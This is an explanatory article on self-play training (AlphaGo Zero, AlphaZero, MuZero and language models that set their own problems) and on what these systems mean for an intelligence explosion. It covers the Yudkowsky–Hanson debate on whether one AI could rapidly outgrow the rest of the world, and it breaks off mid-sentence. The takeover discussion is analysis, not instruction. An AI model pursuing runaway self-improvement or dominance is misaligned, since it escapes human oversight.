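# Does self-play in closed domains show that AI can improve without external data?

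## What does it mean to improve without external data?

Self-play is a method of training an AI system on experience it produces itself, by playing against copies of itself or setting tasks for them. Researchers used it for checkers, backgammon and chess well before it became famous. Its best-known product is AlphaGo Zero, a program for Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to control more of the board. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced the program in 2017 (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*). The program started from random moves, studied no human games and overtook every earlier version of AlphaGo.

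Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Many now train on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and some experimental ones also write the problems. Papers about them describe this as using "zero data" or learning without human input. How much these claims mean depends on what counts as data, and what people still supply varies widely between systems.

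### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1* gives the standard account for beginners. An agent observes its environment and takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the new situation is. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and training adjusts the network. An episode is one run of situations and actions from beginning to end. In Go, an episode is one game, the policy gives a probability to every legal move, and the reward can be as simple as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given once, at the end of the game.

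The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected total reward, J(π) = E[R(τ)], where R(τ) is the total reward in an episode τ and the average is over the episodes that π tends to produce. Changing the policy changes these episodes, so the next round of learning uses different training data.

A Go program also needs an opponent. Human opponents are slow, and a fixed computer opponent stops being useful once the program beats it every time. Self-play avoids both problems by having one program play both colours. The opponent is then always as strong as the learner, every game has a winner, and the program can play as many games as the available computing power allows.

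With language models, a problem-setter takes the place of the opponent. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a short Python program and an input for it. A computer runs the program and records the output. The same model then has to predict that output from the program and the input. If the program reverses a list and drops the first item, and the input is 1, 2, 3, the right answer is 2, 1. In other versions of the puzzle, the model has to find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples of what it does.

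Go and these Python puzzles are closed domains, which means their rules are fully known and a computer can run them without anyone observing the outside world. Given any Go position and move, a short program can compute the next position exactly. But to find out whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, somebody has to give it to patients and measure the effect.

The same task can fall on either side of this line. Old Atari video games form a closed domain as long as they run inside a computer. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) put these games on a small screen, pointed a camera at it and built a robot that pushes a real joystick. This setup created two problems that can't be predicted from the rules of the games. The robot responds roughly 165 milliseconds after a picture appears on the screen, not counting the time it takes to choose an action. They also found that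 small differences between the conditions in which a policy learned and those in which it later ran could badly hurt its performance.

A verifier is a procedure that decides whether an output is correct without a human judging it. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that solving a sudoku means trying many candidates, while checking a finished grid is trivial. The rules of Go, the tests that programmers write for their code, and the software that checks formal proofs can also serve as verifiers. A verifier may cover less than it seems to. For example, the rules of Go determine who won, but not whether the fortieth move was good.

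A base model is a language model that has learned to predict a very large body of mostly human text and has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. After the words "the capital of France is", it gives a high probability to "Paris", because that is how such sentences usually continue in its training text. Developers often train it further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For example, the model works through a maths problem, a verifier compares its final answer with the correct one, and the model gets a reward if they match.

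### Five kinds of outside input

External data is any information that reaches the learner from outside its own training loop. The phrase covers at least five different things:

- examples of good behaviour, such as the games of Go masters, worked solutions, or recordings of a person steering a robot arm;
- tasks to practise on, meaning a stock of separate problems that somebody has picked out, like a collection of exam questions;
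- feedback on success, which is whatever decides that an attempt was good: an answer key, a human judge, a scoring rule;
- a starting model that has already learned from human text;
- observations of the world, through cameras, instruments or experiments.

Training methods for language models have gradually required fewer kinds of data from people. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate worked answers, so each example needs a question, a chain of reasoning and a solution. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as Zhao and colleagues describe it, needs only the question and the solution. In their own method, the model writes the questions and Python works out the solutions, so people supply neither.

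*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) trained a four-legged robot without a simulator or demonstrations. The robot started on its back, and within about an hour it could roll over, stand up and walk. But the researchers had written the reward, which contains a fairly detailed description of walking. Of its five terms, one is for keeping the body upright, three are for the angles of the hips, shoulders and knees, and one is for moving forward at the right speed. Each term counts only while the terms before it are at least 0.7. The researchers also intervened by hand whenever the robot reached the end of its training area.

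In the table below, "yes" means that people or the outside world supply the input. The two language models go directly from a base model to reinforcement learning with a verifier, and the robot is similar to Wu's.

| Case | Examples of good behaviour | Tasks to practise on | Feedback on success | Starting model trained on human text | Observations of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go program trained by self-play | No | No | Yes | No | No |
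| Language model trained on human-written maths problems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language model that writes its own problems | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot learning by trial | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

People chose the game of Go and decided that the robot should walk. The table counts these choices under feedback because they reach the learner only through the scoring rule, but one could argue for a "yes" under tasks in both rows.

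The Go program does not deserve a "no" for feedback, even though it plays and scores all its games without help, because people supplied the scoring rule. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues say they built in the rules (including the legal moves and the scoring), the grid shape of the board, and its symmetries. Whether to call a rule "data" is partly a matter of taste, but it is certainly information, and no amount of random play would have produced it.

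The "no" for observations in the language-model rows means only that no new measurements come in during reinforcement learning. Human text contains an enormous record of what people have seen and measured, but this record is included in the table only as part of the starting model.

The starting model is the easiest of the five inputs to overlook. In what is usually called zero-data training, a base model makes up its own problems, and the "zero" refers only to this stage. The data the model was trained on beforehand still affects the results. Zhao and colleagues ran their procedure on two base models of the same size, one of them a variant specialised in code. The code variant began 3.6 points behind the other on mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead.

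Pretraining also shapes which problems a model invents. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several models to generate 1,000 queries each without examples, and different models produced markedly different collections. The two most varied collections scored 12.0 and 11.1 on the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. Prompting that drew on a whole pool of human-written instructions raised the score to 29.1. Without examples, then, the models drew their problems from a range set by their pretraining, and a modest amount of outside material widened that range considerably. The Vendi score doesn't measure whether the extra variety improves training, so this is evidence about where the tasks come from and only indirectly about their value.

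### Three claims that often run together

The most modest claim is that a system can improve without human examples. AlphaGo Zero showed this for Go, and Wu's robot also learns without them. But the robot constantly receives measurements from its joints as it learns, so a system can learn without human examples and still use outside information.

Improvement without any outside information is a much stronger claim, and taken literally, it isn't true of anything in the table. Zhao and colleagues write that their model learns "without relying on any external data", but the model had already been pretrained, and the correct answers come from a Python interpreter that people built.

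The claim makes more sense on a weaker reading, in which nothing further enters the system once training begins. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) uses a similar idea, defining a closed system as one with no inputs or outputs. An outside observer may measure how well the learner is doing, but that measurement can't flow back in, so the learner has to rely on feedback from inside the system. The system can start with some material, as in Schaul's example of a theorem-proving system that begins with a proof checker and a collection of statements to prove. AlphaGo Zero and the Python puzzles both qualify on this reading, and the interesting question becomes how far a system can get beyond what it started with.

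*G-Zero* (2026) goes further and drops the verifier too. It describes a training loop for open-ended tasks in which one role of the model poses queries and writes hints, a second role learns from the hints, and an internal signal replaces any outside judge. Its conclusion refers to systems "completely independent of human ground truth". If that held up in general, the feedback column would have its first "no". The starting point would still be a language model trained on human text, which includes many human judgements about what a good answer looks like.

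Improvement without limit concerns how the process unfolds over time, not what goes into it. Schaul distinguishes processes that keep improving indefinitely from those that settle at a final level after a finite time. Either can happen in a closed system. Zhao and colleagues say their loop "can be repeated indefinitely", which is true, but a loop can keep running long after the gains have stopped.

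Yu and colleagues report on models that train repeatedly on pseudo-labels, which are answers treated as correct because the model itself gives them most often. In three rounds, the average score of a small mathematics model rose from 37.1 to 40.3, and that of a larger one from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought little improvement or made results worse, which Yu and colleagues attribute to noise building up in the pseudo-labels. More rounds of self-training therefore don't guarantee improvement, though results from one method on two fairly small models don't establish a ceiling for self-training in general.

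Go can't support the claim that AI can improve without limit either. The version that AlphaGo Zero played ends after at most 722 moves, so there is a best possible way to play, and no program can improve past it. And a process might keep improving indefinitely while depending on outside information at every step, as a laboratory does when it keeps running new experiments.

### Why the answer matters

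Whether AI can improve without external data matters most for the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that improve AI systems. Language models have learned from text that people wrote, and Yu and colleagues start from the worry that most of the high-quality sources are running out. Schaul describes a tipping point at which most of a system's improvement comes from the system itself rather than from human data, labels or preferences. If a system can make its own training signal in any field, a shortage of human data would not slow an intelligence explosion. If it can do so only where a verifier exists, progress may be rapid in mathematics and programming but stall in other fields, perhaps including the parts of AI research that no program can check. Yu and colleagues surveyed studies of self-play in language models and found them concentrated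 in verifiable domains. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) similarly criticizes systems built on code runners and game simulators for staying confined to narrow, predefined areas. Some of that concentration may only reflect where researchers have found it easiest to start.

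## How did AlphaGo Zero learn without human games?

The three versions of AlphaGo that came before AlphaGo Zero first learned to predict the moves in human games, then got stronger through self-play. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016, and AlphaGo Master won 60 out of 60 online games against top professionals in January 2017.

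AlphaGo Zero skipped training on human games, and its neural network started with random weights. Since the result of a game doesn't show which moves were good, the program also needed feedback on each move. It got this by searching ahead before each move.

### One network with two outputs

The network takes a board position s and gives two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The first, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The second, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. A v of 0.1 means a 55% chance of winning, because 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0.1.

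The network receives the position as 17 grids of 19 × 19 numbers. Eight grids show the current player's stones now and on the seven previous turns, eight show the same for the opponent, and the last shows which colour is to play. The network needs the earlier positions because Go forbids repetitions. Unlike earlier versions of AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero doesn't use hand-designed features, separate networks for p and v, or rollouts, which are fast, rough games played to the end to help judge positions.

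### How search finds better moves than the network

Monte Carlo tree search is a way of looking ahead that spends most of its effort on the most promising continuations. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before every move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a path through continuations it has already looked at. At each step it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions it has reached through that move so far, and U is a bonus for moves that the network likes or that the search has rarely tried.
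2. The path ends at a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates this position once and gives a p and a v for it.
3. The program adds this v to the average of every move along the path and raises the visit count of each by one.

The bonus is U = k × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N). P is the probability the network assigns to the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, total visits covers all moves from that position, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose there have been 100 visits in total. A move with P = 0.20 and 9 visits gets a bonus of k × 0.20 × 10 / 10 = 0.20k. A move with P = 0.02 and no visits gets the same bonus, k × 0.02 × 10 / 1 = 0.20k. So the search starts with the moves the network rates as most probable but later tries the others, and in the long run Q matters more than P.

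After 1,600 simulations, the search converts the visit counts into new move probabilities, π. Here π refers only to these probabilities, not to a policy in general. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator", meaning a procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one.

A search guided entirely by the network can produce better moves than the network alone because it is often easier to judge a position after a move's consequences are visible than to foresee them. For example, the network might give a high probability to a move that captures three stones. The search tries the move, follows the opponent's best replies, and a few turns later reaches positions in which the capturing player is about to lose a much larger group. The network gives these positions a low v, which lowers the average for the capture, so the search spends its remaining simulations on other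 moves.

The search doesn't improve on the network's choice at every move. Silver and colleagues write only that the search probabilities "usually" select much stronger moves. If the network also misjudges the later positions, the search will repeat the network's mistake. The results of finished games correct such errors over time, because the rules of Go, not the network, determine who won.

### What the network learns from one position

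The program stores every position from a game together with the search probabilities π and the final result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term measures how far the predicted result was from the real one. The second, summed over all moves, is smallest when p equals π, so minimizing it moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search. The third discourages large weights, which helps prevent overfitting, and its constant c is only 0.0001.

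Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network gives a move a probability of 0.20 and the search then visits it 900 times out of 1,600. The target for this move is 900 / 1,600, or about 0.56. The move adds −0.56 × log 0.20, or about 0.9, to the second term, and training will push the 0.20 up towards 0.56. Suppose also that v was 0.1 and the player won. The squared error is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and training will push v up. If the player had lost, the error would have been (−1 − 0.1)² = 1.21, and training would have pushed v down.

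The next time a similar position comes up, the network's first guess will be closer to what the search found after 1,600 simulations. The new search starts from this better guess and can look further along good lines, so it produces an even better target. Silver and Hassabis describe this as the program becoming "its own teacher", though more precisely, the network learns from the results of combining its guesses with search.

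Several measures help keep the training games varied and guard against a weaker network producing them. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks moves with probability proportional to their visit counts, so that the games differ. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position, with a weight of 25%, so that the search may try any legal move. The network trains on the most recent 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and it starts generating the training games only if it wins more than 55% of them.

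### How strong it became

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. After 36 hours, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had played Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the conditions of that match. AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

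AlphaGo Zero's early games focused on capturing stones, like those of a human beginner, and within 19 hours they showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. It found many standard corner sequences of professional play and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. But it was slow to learn about ladders, long chases across the board that human players learn at the very beginning.

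A second run used a network with twice as many layers in its main part and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then compared several programs at 5 seconds per move, using the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

| Program | Began from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
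| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero loses 2,130 points. Even the finished network played far worse than the search that used it, so it could still learn from the search. But the network alone (bottom row), choosing each move without looking ahead, came within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, which needed both search and 176 graphics processors to play at that level. Much of what the search had found during training had ended up in the network's weights.

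AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 in a 100-game match with two hours per player. AlphaGo Master is the most informative opponent because it used the same learning algorithm and type of network. But it also used hand-designed features and rollouts, and its training started from human games, so the match can't show which of these made it weaker. The match does show that a program without any of them could beat one that had them all.

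### Human games as a teacher

Silver and colleagues tested the effect of human games more directly by training a second network with the same architecture on games from KGS, an online Go server. They kept almost the same loss function but replaced the search probabilities that AlphaGo Zero used as targets with 1 for the move the human played and 0 for every other move.

The human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-play program beat it within 24 hours of training. On a separate collection of professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of moves correctly and the self-play network, after three days, only 49.0%. So the self-play program was the stronger player and the worse imitator. Its predictions of who would win those games were better, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (The text of the paper gives the human-trained network the advantage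 here too, which doesn't fit the paper's own figures.)

A fixed collection of human games is only as good as the people who played them, while the targets from the search improve along with the network. The KGS games also came from amateurs, and the same number of professional games might have trained a stronger network. The experiment therefore shows that imitation was not needed and that imitating these games eventually fell behind self-play. Human games might still be a useful starting point when less computing power is available, since the network trained on them improved faster at first.

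Another experiment shows how much depended on the design of the network. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games, so none of the differences in strength came from additional experience. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older type of network with a residual network, a design from image recognition in which layers can pass their input on unchanged, added over 600 Elo points. Combining the networks for p and v into one added around 600 more. The entire gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points. One can't subtract these gains directly from that gap, because the programs also differed in their search and hardware, but human engineering probably accounts for a large part of the advance that people tend to credit to self-play.

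### AlphaZero: the same method for three games

Some parts of AlphaGo Zero suited only Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed several of these parts and trained the resulting program, AlphaZero, on Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

Rotating or mirroring a Go board gives an equivalent position, so AlphaGo Zero turned each position into eight training examples. Chess doesn't have these symmetries, since pawns only move forwards, so AlphaZero didn't use them for any of its three games (Go, chess and shogi). To allow for draws, AlphaZero predicted the expected result instead of the probability of winning. It also dropped the 400-game test for new networks. The researchers kept the settings nearly the same across the games. The main change was to scale the random noise to the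 typical number of legal moves.

The full results followed a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program built on decades of human chess knowledge, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program. In chess, it first overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 TPUs, and the whole chess run took 44 million games.

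In chess, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Its learned network made up for the smaller search by focusing it on the most promising moves.

AlphaZero, which did not use Go's symmetries, won 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for the same number of steps (not the stronger version from the 40-day run). The symmetries were therefore helpful but not necessary, given enough computing power.

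The researchers used the same algorithm for every game but trained a separate network for each, starting from random weights. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the achievement as general learning from a blank slate, "albeit limited to three games", and points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

### MuZero: a search without the rules

AlphaZero still needed the rules during its search, where a simulator computed the exact position that would follow each move it considered. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that replaces this simulator with a neural network. One part of the network turns the current position into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move and computes the next hidden state and any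 points the move scores. A third part computes p and v for each hidden state, so the search can work much as before.

To train its model, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game and runs the model five steps ahead along the moves the players made. At each step, it compares the model's policy with the search probabilities, its value with the later result, and its reward with the reward in the real game. The hidden state only has to contain whatever is useful for these three predictions, so it doesn't have to look like a Go board.

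AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game in three ways, and MuZero replaced all three with a learned network. The network learned to predict what follows from a move. It learned to give hardly any probability to illegal moves, because these never occur in the games it trains on. It also learned to keep predicting the same value after a game has ended, because MuZero's search doesn't detect the end of a game and can continue past it.

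MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, with less computation for each position. Its median score across 57 Atari video games was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,920% for the previous best program, and it outscored that program in 42 of the games.

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero's mastery as achieved "without any knowledge of the game rules", which is true inside its search. But a computer with the complete rules still ran every game that MuZero learned from, listed the legal moves in the current position and decided the result. MuZero learned the rules' consequences from millions of these games, and could not have done so if nothing had enforced the rules.

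The MuZero experiments on Ms. Pac-Man give the clearest evidence that search drives the learning. The researchers replaced the search-based training with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from rewards, and kept the network size and amount of training the same. The program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Training with more simulations per move also gave faster progress and higher scores, although six simulations, too few to try each of the game's eight possible actions, were enough to learn an effective policy.

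Search helps a trained program more in some games than in others. In Go, MuZero played better with longer searches, up to 10 seconds, which is a hundred times longer than its searches in training. In the Atari games, performance was already good with one simulation and levelled off at around 100. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model is less accurate in Atari.

### What people still supplied

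None of the three programs needed human games, but all of them needed other things from people.

| Input from people | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games to imitate | No | No | No |
| A computer that runs and scores the real games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact rules inside the search | Yes | Yes | Only the legal moves in the current position |
| A format for positions and moves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
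| Symmetries of the board | Yes | No | No |
| The tree search algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search settings tuned for the game | Yes | Mostly shared | Mostly shared |

Some of these inputs required design choices beyond stating the rules. Human scoring systems for Go aren't well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders, which happens often in random play. The researchers therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which lets a computer score any position. For chess, they encoded each position as 119 grids, including some for castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress. They encoded each move as one of 4,672 possibilities. The exact format seems to matter little, at least for moves. When Silver and colleagues tried a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

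AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run started with random network weights, but the researchers had already optimised its search settings using the network from the three-day run, so it did not start entirely from nothing.

### Is this a blank slate?

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero started "tabula rasa", Latin for a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected to this description in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats a system's abilities as a function of four things, f(a, r, k, e), where a is built-in algorithms, r is built-in ways of representing things, k is built-in knowledge and e is experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be tiny, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

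AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its design relied on human knowledge. Its programmers wrote the tree search, which the program did not learn through play. They also chose convolutional layers, which detect the same pattern of stones wherever it appears on the board. They built in symmetries for Go but not for chess, and Marcus points out that this choice required human knowledge of both games. Many of the researchers knew Go well, and one of the authors was the professional player Fan Hui. Marcus says the program illustrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

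He compares AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind program for Atari games, which had no built-in rules, game-specific format or tree search. He suspects that the Atari program would have failed at Go, and that DeepMind may even have tried this without reporting it. If it would have failed, AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its additional built-in structure. The unreported attempt is only a guess, but DeepMind's own results give good support to the claim about structure. Removing the search at play time lowered AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 Elo points, and the two changes to the network each added about 600.

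Marcus is right on the literal question, and the facts are less disputed than the title "without Human Knowledge" suggests, because Silver and colleagues list the built-in knowledge of Go in their own paper. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues define "tabula rasa" as learning without domain-specific human knowledge or data. On this definition, a tree search doesn't count against the claim if the same search works for chess, shogi and Go.

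The question is then how far the built-in parts can be reused, and the later programs are partly evidence against Marcus's view. He expected that a system for both board games and Atari would probably need more built-in machinery than either existing program. MuZero does add a component, its learned model of the game, but it needs less knowledge of any particular game than AlphaZero did. Marcus also complained that these programs relied entirely on programmers for the rules of a new game, and MuZero's search no longer does. The convolutional layers are also less tied to Go than they might seem, since they worked for chess even though its rules depend on the exact square and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

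His other objection has held up better. He argues that success with a small set of built-in parts on one kind of task tells us little about less similar tasks. He thought AlphaZero's parts might well be enough for two-player games in which nothing is hidden or left to chance. MuZero extended the range to single-player video games, but Schrittwieser and colleagues note that it doesn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. Each new game also requires training from scratch, whereas a person who knows chess can learn a variant in minutes.

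AlphaGo Zero used none of the millions of games that human players have left behind, but it was given the rules of Go. Those rules fit into a short program, so defenders of the blank-slate description can fairly call the input small. Its length is a poor measure of its value, though, because the program can produce any number of games and score every one correctly. For most problems outside games, nobody knows how to write a program that does the same.

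## What did AlphaGo Zero imply for an intelligence explosion?

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had been arguing about an intelligence explosion for nine years. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought a single AI system would probably one day outgrow the rest of the world within weeks or even hours, which he called "foom". Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, agreed that AI could make the world economy grow much faster, but he expected many systems and companies to improve together, with none getting far ahead. Both wrote about what AlphaGo Zero meant for their dispute.

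### The positions before AlphaGo Zero

The argument began on a blog in 2008 and later came out as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened it with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses them to make better ones, and keeps nearly all of this to itself until it can take over most industries. He then described a real team, led by Douglas Engelbart, that had come close to trying this. It built computer tools to help it build better tools, and in 1968 it gave the public its first look at the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ideas, and that these insights usually come from a large community of builders and users.

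Yudkowsky gave the most weight to how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into the competitor. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world but Engelbart's team had not.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether ability comes more from architecture, the basic design of a mind or program, or from content, which is everything it has picked up, including facts, crafts and customs. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that compares their predictions with events up to GPT-4, quotes Hanson's example of people with improved brains who live alone in a forest. Hanson expected the rest of humanity to outcompete them because it has much more content. Yudkowsky's example was the human species, which overtook animals that had a head start of millions of years. He attributed this to architecture. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two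 important ones, separated the AI of the time from human level.

AlphaGo Zero had a simple architecture and no human Go content, so it looked like a test of this disagreement.

### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, makes three claims, which depend on different assumptions.

Go players had developed opening sequences and tactics over centuries and taught them to children from an early age. AlphaGo Zero used none of this knowledge and played better. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, such bodies of knowledge should prevent AI from improving rapidly in many domains at once. Yudkowsky had said that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap," and he thought AlphaGo Zero had proved him right.

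AlphaGo Zero's result carries over to other fields only if their knowledge resembles knowledge of Go. Everything people know about good play follows from the rules, so a program that plays enough games can rediscover it. A reader of Yudkowsky's post, entirelyuseless2, pointed out that most human knowledge isn't like this. For example, people who have never been to China have to rely on what others say and write about it. AlphaGo Zero also used human knowledge in its design, since its tree search and residual network both built on research published outside DeepMind. This is the kind of accumulation Hanson had in mind.

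Yudkowsky also argued that one laboratory had done what, in Hanson's view, should take a whole market of companies supplying specialised parts. He wrote that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, it was because Google had its own TPU chips, because DeepMind knew how to use existing ideas, or both.

DeepMind's lead in Go lasted about three years, and a lead that short in one board game is far from outgrowing the rest of the world. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang, who works on neural networks for robots, discussed KataGo, an open-source project by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street. In 2020, KataGo cut the computing power needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40. Jang wasn't certain whether it is stronger than AlphaGo Zero, but most serious players now train against KataGo.

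In two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that no professional could hope to beat them. Most of Yudkowsky's case for foom had been about AI that improves itself, but here the rapid gains came from people improving and simplifying the architecture. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

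I think this is Yudkowsky's most interesting point, but the program's three days of training make its learning look more efficient than it was. A reader of his post estimated that a serious player who plays two games a day for 60 years would play about 44,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million, more than 100 times as many. The comparison with humanity as a whole favors the program. If 120 million people have each played 44,000 games, they have played about 5 trillion in total, a million times as many as the program. Another reader, ChristianKl, objected that counting games misses much of how people learn Go, since strong players also solve problems and discuss positions. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the program learned quickly mainly because it could play quickly. The same number of laboratory trials, run one after another at a week each, would take about 96,000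 years.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. He conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but added that humans had still needed centuries to learn it. He said sceptics could now fall back on the claim that the real world contains "empirical bits", facts that are very hard to learn even for an AI that fits centuries of human-style learning into three days. But they would also have to claim that humans gathered these facts over centuries of culture, and that an AI could not quickly absorb them from us, even though we learn them from each other. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", because he believed the world would end if it was false, and asked people to look out for evidence against it.

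This assumes both that an AI can quickly learn what people have written down and that it can quickly discover what nobody knows yet. One could be true without the other. An AI might read the whole medical literature in a week and still have to wait years for the results of a drug trial.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that the issue had always been how fast one system's abilities could grow compared with those of the rest of the world combined, across a range of tasks about as broad as the economy, not how fast AI could progress in a single domain. He said AI had often advanced quickly in narrow domains, but its average progress across all domains had been slow. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

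Hanson treated AlphaGo Zero as another in a long list of simple, general tools. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, makes superhuman predictions in many fields. None of these tools had brought human-level AI close. Most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and the main difficulty for programmers is usually managing that complexity. Hanson argued that the architecture of such systems matters much less than the mass of detail.

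Hanson also described the view he rejected, that once there are enough good tools, a few obvious combinations of them might do almost every job in the economy, and that the team that finds the last missing tool might then set off an intelligence explosion. He granted that neither view was easy to prove wrong. He wrote that the best evidence would be how complex broad and capable systems turn out to be. The human brain is arguably one such system, and AI systems of that kind would provide more evidence once they existed.

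Several readers thought Hanson was giving AlphaGo Zero too little weight. Earlier game programs had combined many specialised parts, and AlphaGo Zero removed a lot of them and got stronger. That makes it an example of one tool replacing a complicated combination, not just one more tool. Hanson replied by comparing such advances to terrorist attacks. A big attack is weak evidence that attacks are becoming more common, but every day without one is weak evidence that they are becoming rarer, so the whole record may show no change. The statistical reasoning is sound, but it supports Hanson only if the record really shows no change. One reader already counted AlphaGo Zero as the third or fourth case of its kind, because neural networks had done something similar in image recognition and Atari games.

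Hanson's argument from the brain also has a weakness. As another reader noted, a single example of evolved intelligence shows how much complexity is enough for general intelligence, but provides very little evidence of how much is necessary.

Some readers also said what would change their minds. One who leaned towards Hanson said he would move towards Yudkowsky if there were a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, or if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Another would expect a fast takeoff if people's differing abilities at economically important tasks came mainly from trial and error and less from drawing on shared culture. A third would count it as evidence against foom if researchers worked hard on networks that rewrite their own weights and design but saw no large improvements.

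In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that "lumpy" innovations, single changes that make a big difference to a system's performance, could change his view. Evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates would also influence him. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, thought the evidence on brains favoured Hanson. He cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which says that three-year-old children do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most parts of IQ-like tests and beat them only at social learning. McCluskey asked why, if humans have much better general intelligence, it is so hard to see at that age. One possible answer is that children mature more slowly, so I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison.

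Yudkowsky asked others to look for evidence against the sceptics' assumption, but his post names no result that would count against his own view.

### Christiano's reading

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), wrote about AlphaGo Zero in the same month and drew a quite different lesson. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017), he describes the program as an instance of a more general training method:

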